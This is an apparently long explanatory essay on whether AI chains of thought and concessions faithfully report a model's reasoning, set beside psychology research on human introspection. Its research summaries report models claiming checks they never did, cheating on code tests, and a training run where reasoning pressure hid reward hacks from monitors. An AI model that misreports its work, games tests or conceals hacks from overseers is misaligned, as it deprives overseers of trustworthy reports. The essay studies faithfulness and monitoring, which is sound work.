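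Arcuschin and colleagues also studied problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One is to find the positive whole numbers *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which didn't work. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more. Its final answer, *n* = 1, was correct, but its reasoning contained no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the deduction obviously invalid.

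A speaker who says "After careful examination" or "I took your point about the cost into account" is claiming to have done some work. A model that can write one of these phrases without doing the work can presumably do the same with the other. Models that wrote a long chain of thought before answering took these shortcuts less often.

### How a model adds two numbers

A model's behaviour can show that its explanation is wrong without showing how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered simple questions, including 36 + 59.

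The model used two routes at the same time. One estimated that the sum was somewhere in the low nineties. The other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. A total near 92 that ends in 5 must be 95, and the model gave that answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. That method correctly gives 95, but the researchers found no sign in their tracing that the model had used it. The model learned to add by getting sums right, and it learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the calculation. People also give textbook accounts of things they do in other ways, so the mismatch alone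 doesn't show that machines are unusual.

This is the clearest example of how a model could be wrong about its own weighing without intending to deceive. Human writing is full of advice that sets one consideration against another, and a model can learn from it to write "the gearbox outweighs the price" whether or not anything inside the model compared the two. The example is limited, though, because the model explained the sum after answering it. If it had written out the carrying first, later steps could have used those digits, and the written method might have been the one it actually used.

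### Answers settled before the reasoning

A model writes its chain of thought before its final answer, but it may have settled on the answer before writing any of it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small non-reasoning models. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason about a yes-or-no question. They then took the difference between the average activity in cases that ended in yes and in cases that ended in no, and used it to predict the answers to new questions.

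The prediction scored above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored above 0.99 for every model on questions about whether a social interaction was acceptable, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning usually made the models more accurate on the deduction problems, which suggests that they were partly working out the answer as they wrote.

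An early prediction could mean only that a question was easy, so Cox and colleagues also pushed the internal activity towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. This changed the answer far more often than most pushes of the same size in a random direction, and it also changed the reasons the model gave. One model had correctly treated Lionel Messi as a footballer, but after the push it wrote that he was a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. In other cases a model stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. In a reasoning model, the push rarely changed the answer, so the result may not carry over to the models people now use for difficult questions.

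Other researchers have studied longer chains of thought. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues (2026) found models committing to an answer early and then continuing to write reasoning that no longer affected it. Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the text influenced the answer less and less after about 70% to 85% of the chain.

A concession that appears after the model has settled on its answer can't have helped to decide it. Suppose a chain of thought says near the end, "The user is right that the repair is cheaper. However, the gearbox is a concern." If the model had already decided several paragraphs earlier to recommend replacing the car, those sentences are post-hoc rationalisation. But the model processes the user's message before it writes anything, so the objection itself could still have influenced the answer.

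### Which sentences did the work

Readers tend to assume that they can pick out the important steps in a chain of thought. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered. They cut a chain of thought just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step:

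*importance of a step = chance of the original answer after it − chance of the original answer before it*

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set the problem up incorrectly and should check again. This did not change the chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote, in almost the same tone, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

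Du and colleagues asked language models to identify which reasoning steps mattered. The better models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what the measurement noise allowed. Training a model for this task helped a good deal when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. The written reasoning seems to contain only part of the information about what led the model to its answer.

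Many answers did not depend heavily on any later step. With extended thinking, 61% of the smallest model's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 24% without it. Wrong answers, by contrast, were seldom settled at the start, and the model usually reached them through its reasoning. The models were small and nearly all the problems were mathematical, so the results may not apply to advice about cars.

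The method would work well on a concession. With an open-weight model, a researcher could stop the chain of thought just before "the user makes a valid point about the price", let the model finish it 50 times, and then do the same from just after that sentence. If the model recommended replacing the car 45 times before the sentence and 30 times after it, the concession would have affected the advice. If it did so 45 times in both cases, the concession would have made no difference. The original chain of thought could contain exactly the same words in either case, so a user could not tell from reading it whether the concession had affected the advice.

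### Training that acts on the written reasoning

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google analysed the run to estimate the effects of this pressure, and looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

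Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results: during the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the features of solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was going away.

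In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less. The first run was not part of any production model, and at the end of it the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks in its reasoning. But it was a small run, and a developer who pushed harder for reasoning that looked good might do more damage. Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

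Developers can't protect the final answer in the same way, because much of the training is meant to improve it. If people reward replies that acknowledge their arguments, a model can earn more reward either by giving those arguments more weight or by writing "you make a valid point" more often without changing how it decides. The phrase is probably easier to learn, and a person who rates one reply at a time can't tell which of the two the model has done.

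## The view that a model's stated reasoning is incomplete but informative

Suppose a model advises a user to replace a twelve-year-old car because of its gearbox, but doesn't mention that the opinion of the user's brother also influenced the advice. A hint test would count the model's reasoning as unfaithful, though it is only incomplete.

Zaman and Srivastava think that researchers often mistake this kind of incompleteness for unfaithfulness. They were answering *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), which challenges treating a chain of thought as an explanation of how a model works. It estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did this, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. Zaman and Srivastava argue only that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that the reasons it did write were false. They don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful.

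### Other tests of the same reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava began by repeating the hint test on three small models. The suggested answer came from a Stanford professor, appeared in the question's metadata, or was marked with black squares. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model left the hint out of its chain of thought at least 80% of the time.

They then gave the failed chains of thought two other tests. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on what it wrote. In the other, they retrained the model to forget the content of a single step and asked the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changed, the knowledge in that step had contributed to the original answer.

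For every task and kind of hint, at least half of the chains of thought the researchers could test from Llama-3.2-3B passed the forgetting test. Fewer passed the test with the dots, though the pass rate was above 20% in many settings and reached 60% in one. Among two larger models, this rate reached 72%.

A chain of thought passes the forgetting test if any one of its steps does, so one with five invented reasons and one real one could still pass. The researchers could run that test only where the model gave the same answer without a chain of thought, and in most of those cases replacing the chain of thought with dots would presumably leave the answer unchanged too. The two tests therefore tend to pass different chains of thought, since the dots test passes text the model used and the forgetting test passes text containing something the model knows and uses.

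Incompleteness is also no defence for a model that writes "I took the price into account" when the price made no difference.

### Asking for more than one account

If a model omits a hint only because it can't write down everything, it should mention the hint in some other attempt at the same question. Zaman and Srivastava measure this with faithful@k, the chance that at least one of *k* chains of thought mentions the hint. They count only attempts that ended in the hinted answer:

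*faithful@k = 1 − (ways to choose k attempts that all omit the hint ÷ ways to choose any k attempts)*

Suppose 10 attempts end in the hinted answer and two of them mention the hint. If the researchers choose one attempt at random, the score is 20%. If they choose five, there are 252 possible sets, and 56 of them include neither attempt that mentions the hint, so faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. If none of the 10 attempts mentions the hint, the score is zero however many the researchers choose.

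With the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts hardly helped any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that models often fail to mention the professor because their stated reasoning is incomplete, but that they may be unable to report some other hints. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three kinds of hint.

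A critic can reply that the score must rise with *k* whenever a few attempts mention the hint. A model that mentioned the professor at random in one attempt out of eight would score 0.88 at 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava answer that random mentions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, and they found that growth differed between hints. But the results would look much the same if the models mentioned the professor occasionally and the metadata almost never.

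The measure also relies on another model to judge whether each chain of thought mentions the hint, and that model was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers got the same results when they repeated their other two tests on chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, but this doesn't correct the errors in faithful@k. Also, a user who asks about a car normally reads only one reply rather than sixteen.

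### How an unmentioned influence reaches the answer

A hint can affect an answer directly or through what the model writes. To separate these routes, Zaman and Srivastava first added the hint to the question but kept the chain of thought that the model had written without it. Then they removed the hint from the question and supplied the chain of thought written with it. Even when that text didn't mention the professor, it significantly affected the probability of the hinted answer for every small model and task.

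In the car example, the prompt might mention that the brother would scrap the car, and the model might then write three paragraphs about the gearbox. A researcher could give those paragraphs to the same model in a conversation where nobody mentions a brother. If the paragraphs make the model more likely to recommend replacing the car, they carry part of the brother's influence, and the model didn't simply add them after deciding.

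A sceptic can accept that stated reasoning helps cause a decision and still distrust it as an explanation. Someone who wants a new car may dwell on their current car's gearbox until it really does convince them to replace the car. Their reasoning has then helped cause the decision, but it is a misleading account of it, because they would have dwelt on something else if they had wanted to keep the car.

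Zaman and Srivastava also looked for the hint inside the models as they wrote chains of thought that never mentioned it. They used a technique that converts activity partway through a model's calculation into likely words. Words related to the hint often appeared near "answer", at the start of numbered steps, and around "however" and "on the other hand". So an influence missing from the stated reasoning may be active just as that reasoning turns from a concession to the counterargument. But the technique is coarse, and the researchers found these patterns in passages they had selected because the technique found such words there.

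### Reasoning a model can't do without

If a model can't solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, the writing must carry information about how it reached the answer. In the same way, most people can't multiply 4,738 by 6,291 in their heads, so someone who gets the right answer on paper has almost certainly used what they wrote. METR, which evaluates AI models, made a similar case for chains of thought in August 2025, as did Emmons and colleagues the same year.

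A model can copy a professor's answer to a multiple-choice question without writing out any reasoning, which could help to explain why models omit so much in hint tests. In March 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that models could do little to control their chain of thought when asked, which suggests that they would also find it hard to disguise written reasoning they needed.

This argument applies less well to advice about a car than to long multiplication. A model may need to write out the running costs of two cars over five years, but it can probably form the opinion that the gearbox matters more than the price without writing anything. Concessions usually concern opinions, recommendations and matters of taste. The argument therefore gives a user more reason to trust the sums in a chain of thought than the sentence that weighs one reason against another.

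Models can also do more and more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade as the technology develops.

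### Sufficient and necessary reasoning

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives a more precise way to ask whether a chain of thought is informative. It defines a chain of thought as sufficient if it determines the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer.

To measure sufficiency, a second model reads the chain of thought and calculates how much uncertainty about the answer remains. If it gives "replace" a probability of 97% and "repair" 3%, about 0.19 bits of uncertainty remain. If it gives each 50%, 1 bit remains, the most possible with two options.

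The two tests can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought, "The gearbox is slipping and new brakes won't fix that, so the car isn't worth repairing." Anyone could guess the advice from this, so the text is sufficient. But if a researcher edits the text to say the gearbox is fine, and the model still recommends replacing the car, the original text wasn't necessary.

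Suppose the chain of thought contains only "900 + 1,400 = 2,300", the cost of new brakes and a reconditioned gearbox. A reader can't tell from this what the model will advise. But if changing the total to 9,300 reverses the advice, then the advice depended on the sum, even though the sum alone didn't determine it.

Jia and colleagues also require completeness, which they define statistically. Once someone has read the chain of thought, the original question should tell them almost nothing more about the answer. If knowing about the brother still helps to predict the advice, his influence has bypassed the written reasoning. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, interprets Turpin's 2023 experiment similarly. According to the post, the experiment refuted the naive picture in which the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought. That does not settle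 how much of the question's effect does pass through the text.

Sufficiency is the easiest of these properties to achieve, because a chain of thought that ends with the recommendation reveals the answer whatever came before it. Necessity is harder to measure. When a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Qwen also did better on the sufficiency measure. But when Jia and colleagues blocked each model's access to its chain of thought while it answered, Qwen's answers shifted less, which made it seem to need its reasoning less. They prefer a measure that estimates how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token, and Qwen did do better on that one. However, it only approximates the effect of actually changing the text.

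### Training models to give better accounts

Jia and colleagues also tried several ways to make training favour answers that depend on the chain of thought. In one, only the tokens in the chain of thought contributed directly to the changes training made to the model.

They tested this on arithmetic questions that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, a model learned to follow the guess but seldom mentioned it. All the altered methods made it mention the guess much more often. In another task, models had to repair faulty code but learned to cheat by listing the answers that the visible tests expected. The altered methods didn't stop the cheating, but most of them made the models reveal it more often in their chain of thought.

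Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought for helping a reader predict what the model would do in a different situation. For cues such as a professor's opinion, the method works like this:

1. Ask a question with the cue, and again without it.
2. Give a second model the chain of thought from the version with the cue, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
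3. If it predicts correctly, treat the chain of thought as a good example.
4. If it doesn't, have the original model rewrite the chain of thought to state the cue's influence, and train on a rewrite that leads to a correct prediction.

The training also discourages a model from claiming that a cue influenced it when the cue had no effect. A model may make this kind of false claim in a concession, such as "the price nearly changed my advice."

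The training improved the second model's score by 35 points on questions with cues, but it improved predictions by only 2 points on more general variations, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question. The gains also didn't carry over to dissuading cues, which count against an answer. A user's objection is a reason against the model's recommendation, so the method failed in the kind of case that most resembles a concession.

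In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose more broadly that developers train models to give consistent answers. If two users ask the same question and differ only in what they would like to hear, a model should give both the same answer. Its behavior should also match its descriptions of itself. For example, a model might write that it would recommend repairing the car if the gearbox were sound. Developers could then tell it in another conversation that the gearbox is sound and see whether it recommends the repair.

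If a model's description of its reasoning doesn't match its advice, developers can train it to change either one. Changing the advice would make the description true of later answers, but it would still have been false when the model gave it. A user who wants reliable advice may not mind, but this wouldn't help anyone who wants to know how the model reached its earlier answer.

Pres and colleagues offer more of a proposal than a tested solution, and they cite an experiment in which training for consistency made sycophancy worse. The method also needs descriptions that predict something and so can turn out to be false, such as "I would advise the repair if the gearbox were sound". A description like "I took the price into account" is little use because it fits almost any later behaviour.

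### Whether models can report what happens inside them

Training can teach a model to describe its behaviour accurately without giving it any insight into its own workings. Researchers have therefore tested whether models have information about themselves that an outsider doesn't. Hase and Potts describe a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own output for a particular prompt more accurately than another model could. In a 2025 version, Li and colleagues asked the model to predict how it would have answered a question without a cue. This is close to asking, "What would you have said if I hadn't mentioned the price?"

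In late 2025, Anthropic reported that its models had a limited but functional ability to introspect. Its researchers inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything, and sometimes it did.

However, noticing a planted concept is very different from knowing why the model chose one recommendation over another. Predicting an answer also doesn't require knowing its causes. A man may know from habit that he will order the fish but be wrong about why he likes it. The model that added 36 and 59 gave the right total, then described a method it apparently hadn't used.

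Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to read a model's internal activity by training two copies of the model. One copy describes a piece of the activity in words, the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. When the researchers applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. They confirmed these findings with other methods.

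A researcher using a tool like this might look at what happens when a model writes "valid" and find a comparison of the price with the gearbox, or only an expectation that the user would like some agreement. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and the sceptic will point out that they are yet more plausible text from a language model. Tools that pick out single concepts have a similar weakness. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one such tool, partly by filtering out spurious words.

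Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Someone chatting with a commercial model can't use these methods.

### The removal test

A user can test a model's concession without seeing inside the model, by removing or reversing the point it conceded and checking whether the advice changes. The rest of the conversation should stay the same, and the user should still object to the advice, because a model may react to any objection. For example, a user who objected to replacing a car by saying "new brakes cost only £900" could instead say "I'm not convinced", and in another conversation "new brakes would cost £9,000", which is a reason to replace the car.

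Here are invented results for three models that write "you make a valid point" every time the user objects. The figures show how often each one recommends replacing the car in 100 conversations of each kind:

| What the user says after the first advice | Model that weighs the price | Model that ignores the price | Model that yields to any objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please confirm your advice." | 85 | 85 | 85 |
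| "I'm not convinced." | 82 | 84 | 60 |
| "New brakes cost only £900." | 60 | 85 | 61 |
| "New brakes would cost £9,000." | 97 | 86 | 59 |

Only the first model treats the price as a reason. It still recommends replacing the car in most conversations when told that the brakes cost £900, so a user who tried each message once might see the same advice every time. Repeating each message many times would show the change in how often the model recommends replacement. A user could instead ask how confident the model is, but the answer would be another self-report. With an open-weight model, a researcher can calculate the probability of each recommendation directly.

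Small differences mean little without many repetitions. In ten conversations of each kind, a drop from eight recommendations to six could easily be chance, but in a hundred of each, a drop from 82 to 60 is unlikely to be.

Removing a point can also make it look unimportant when it wasn't. The model has probably learned that brakes usually cost less than another car, so its answer may reflect this even if the user never mentions the price. Reversing the point is more revealing, because it leaves no gap for the model to fill with what it has learned. But the reversed point has to be believable. A model told that brakes cost £9,000 may treat the figure as a typing error, or infer that the car is rare and worth saving.

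Removing one reason at a time can also make reasons that matter look irrelevant. If the gearbox and the brother's opinion would each be enough for the model to recommend replacement, removing either one alone won't change the recommendation. The tester therefore has to remove them together as well as separately.

With an open-weight model, a researcher can also change the price in the chain of thought while leaving the question alone. Jia and colleagues did this with the professor's guess, changing the number in either the question or the chain of thought and comparing how far the answer moved. Under ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the number in the question. If a model's advice changes when the price is changed in the question, but not when it is changed in the chain of thought, then the price influenced the advice without the model's written reasoning about it having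 any effect.

A user can test the model's account of itself in the same way, by asking what it would advise if the brakes cost £9,000 and then trying that price in a new conversation. If its predictions are correct for different prices too, the user can rely on the model's account of how price affects its advice, even without knowing how it compares the price with the gearbox.

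## How accurately people report their own reasoning

Psychologists test people's explanations of their choices by changing something that affects a choice and then asking people why they made it. In many experiments, people don't mention what the psychologist changed and sincerely give another sensible reason, but in others they describe their own reasons very well.

### The stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the most famous of these experiments. Interviewers posing as consumer researchers in a shop showed 52 passers-by a row of four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left.

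No shopper gave a garment's position as a reason for choosing it. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or were talking to a "madman". Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, after they tried and failed to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments. They suggest that shoppers look from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen the later items.

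The stockings were identical, so a shopper who praised the knit of the last pair can't have been responding to a real difference. But the pair may well have seemed better made to her, and if so, she described her impression correctly and was wrong only about its cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosopher's reassessment of the case, argues that people who cite it against introspection are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. The defence is fair, but it doesn't help explain why she chose that pair.

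### Explaining oneself from general theories

Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain a choice seldom consult their memory of making it. Instead, they ask themselves what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

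In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this one raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at from 10% to 20% on average. Students who answered "Tide" explained that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all the students could remember them.

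If people explain their own behaviour using general theories, an outsider who shares those theories should be able to explain it just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application from a would-be counsellor. Different versions included or left out five details, such as her good looks, her excellent academic record, or the coffee she spilled over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed what effect such details would have.

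| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had shaped their view of her intelligence, but the outsiders could work it out too, since it is common knowledge that a good academic record suggests intelligence. The outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports barely matched the real effects but still resembled the outsiders' guesses.

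Each of these correlations rests on only five details, so the low ones are very imprecise. Nisbett and Bellows also averaged the readers' reports, which hides any reader who understood her own reasoning unusually well. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers had some access to their mental processes, and complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

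Nisbett and Wilson concede that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also think people are often right about their reasons, but only because the general theories people rely on happen to fit the case.

In another experiment they report, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read it without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the effect. Someone who concedes "that point really made me think" could be similarly mistaken about the point's effect on them.

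The other experiment, by Goethals and Reckman in 1973, shows the opposite error, in which people fail to credit an argument that changed their minds. High-school students discussed whether to bus children between schools for racial integration, and a student working for the researchers argued against whatever the rest of the group believed. Most of those who had favoured busing changed sides. When the researchers then asked for their original opinions, warning that they would check the answers, these students on average remembered having opposed busing all along. None said the discussion had changed their mind.

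### Choices that people never made

The stocking experiment can't show that any particular shopper was wrong about her reasons, because some would have picked the last pair wherever it lay. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could show when an individual was wrong. In it, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and said which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

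People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they claimed afterwards to have noticed. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness. Some people clearly confabulated, justifying their choice by a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others cited a feature of the woman they had originally chosen, such as her smile, when the photograph in front of them showed a solemn face.

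Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as detailed, emotional and confident as those for ordinary choices. Johansson and colleagues raise the radical possibility that this casts doubt on the ordinary explanations too. But many of the explanations, such as "she has a nice face", were so general that they could have applied to either woman, which makes it hard to call them false.

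In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people in a park fill in a survey on moral questions, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of the statements each person had rated. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. People corrected 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of those on current issues, often saying that they must have misread the question. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

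Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. They ran a computer version in which 41 people chose between colour photographs, with eight swaps in 30 trials. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, they looked at a sheet of all the pairs and identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, whether or not they reported the swap.

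Ten people never reported a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight admitted to giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. They knew the reasons weren't theirs, so they were going along with the experimenter rather than confabulating. Someone may likewise say "good point" to keep a conversation pleasant.

This doesn't explain all of the earlier results. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, so they may have missed many of the others. A card trick is also more convincing than a computer that might have malfunctioned. But the original detection rate of 13% probably understates how often people notice that their choices have been swapped.

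### The split-brain interpreter

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Each half controls the opposite hand and receives whatever appears on the opposite side of the visual field. In most people, the left half also controls speech.

In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not seen the snow, so it explained the shovel in terms of the chicken claw, which it had seen. Gazzaniga later called the system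 that produces such explanations the "interpreter".

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* mentions that researchers extrapolated from split-brain patients to other people. That is a large leap, because few people have had the operation, and it cut off the talking half of P.S.'s brain from information it needed, which may be available in an intact brain. The case does show that a person can invent a reason on the spot without any sense of guessing.

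### Reasons found after the verdict

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards, like a lawyer defending a client. In his best-known example, a brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people say at once that this was wrong. When they mention birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminds them that the siblings used contraception and weren't harmed. Many end up saying they can't explain why it was wrong but still know that it was.

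They end by conceding, "You're right that nobody was hurt, but it's still wrong." The speaker has given up every reason offered so far but kept the verdict, which suggests that the verdict never depended on those reasons. Alternatively, people may doubt the story's assurance that no harm followed, or they may think incest is wrong whatever its effects, in which case their only mistake was defending that view by pointing to harm. Haidt also allows that other people's arguments can change a verdict, mainly by prompting a new intuition, so an objection is more likely to change it than solitary reflection is.

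In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. People depend heavily on what others tell them, so they protect themselves against being misled by judging how far to trust a speaker and whether a claim fits what they already believe. If listeners won't take a speaker's word for something, the speaker can still persuade them by starting from things they accept and showing that the conclusion follows. On this view, reasoning is for producing such arguments and judging other people's.

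This would explain why people are so good at finding support for what they already think. It would also make "valid point, but" a natural thing to say, because a listener who cares about the price won't be satisfied by an argument that leaves it out. The speaker would then state the reasons most likely to convince the listener. These can also be the reasons that persuaded the speaker, but the theory doesn't imply that they are.

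People can also be expected to be stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* reports on a 2015 test by Mercier, Johansson, Hall and Trouche. Participants gave arguments for their answers to logic problems and then judged what they thought were other people's arguments, one of which was secretly their own. More than half of those who fell for the trick rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so when it was bad. However, the researchers excluded about half of the participants from the analysis because they noticed the trick. Those participants tended to do better on the problems, so the result may partly reflect carelessness among the rest.

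If the finding holds, speakers don't scrutinize the two halves of a concession equally. They have probably examined the point they grant quite hard, because it came from somebody else, but may have examined their own counterargument much less.

### When people report their reasons well

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems, replied to the sceptics in the 1980s that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what researchers ask and when. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 only has to say what is already in mind, such as "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two". To explain afterwards why they chose a method, they have to remember and interpret, and they can get either wrong. Researchers later compared the two kinds of report and, in every task they tried, found substantial forgetting or fabrication in the retrospective ones.

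The stocking interviewers asked for reasons after the choice, which on this view is the less reliable method. But thinking aloud probably wouldn't have revealed the influence of position either, because it captures only what passes through a person's attention, and the shoppers apparently never thought about position.

The best recent evidence for accurate self-report comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had people choose 100 times between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight each person had given to each attribute, then asked people how much they had cared about each one.

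For the average person, the correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one version of the study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. About half of the participants had relied on a single attribute and only needed to name it, but the rest still averaged 0.75 and 0.82. In a similar study with films, the average was 0.57. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

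Nisbett and Wilson said that an accurate report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each observer all the choices that one participant had made, and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' correlations were still lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against the explanation that participants were drawing on private knowledge of their habits.

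The conditions of the rental study favoured accurate reports. The attributes were laid out in a table, each was a plausible reason for renting a home, and the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to do well in such cases, because the real influences are easy to notice and make sense as reasons. The study shows that people can know how much the kitchen mattered to them, but it did not test whether they would have noticed an influence like the position of the stockings.

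Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves. So when a speaker insists "I know exactly why I decided this," the listener has little extra reason to believe them.

### Sincere and still wrong

Suppose the owner of the twelve-year-old car takes the question to their brother, the mechanic. He advises scrapping the car, hears that new brakes cost only £900, and says, "You make a valid point about the price, but the gearbox is going." How far should the owner trust this as an account of the brother's reasoning?

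The mechanic is probably right about the gearbox. People tend to report an influence on their judgment accurately when it is obvious, when it is a plausible reason, and when they have been taught how much it should count. Nisbett and Wilson give car mechanics as an example, expecting them to know fairly well how they weigh the signs of one fault against another. It also helps that the owner is asking straight away, before the mechanic has had time to forget what he considered and fill the gaps with what he would normally consider.

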